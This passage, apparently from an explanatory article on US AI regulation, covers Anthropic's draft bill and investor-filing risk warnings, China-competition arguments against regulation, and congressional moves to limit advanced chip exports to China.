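Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then said it would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic's warnings can be sincere even if its bill is too weak. That same month, the company told investors in a stock market filing that its own technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is only modest evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

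Competition with China gives opponents of regulation an argument that AI researchers can't answer alone. At the earlier House hearing, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken worried that the United States would tie itself "in knots" over risks, and suspected that China was having no such debate. Trump similarly claimed in September that President Xi had promised to do nothing to hold AI back. A legislator can accept everything Hinton says about superintelligence and still fear that a slower America would let a rival build it first. Specialists on China, or inspectors who can verify an agreement, would do more to address that fear than further consensus among computer scientists.

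Export restrictions appeal both to people who fear China and to some who want to slow AI down. By the start of December, the AI measures most likely to pass that year were limits on selling advanced chips to China, which members wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, supported adding them. The push had gained strength from a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.
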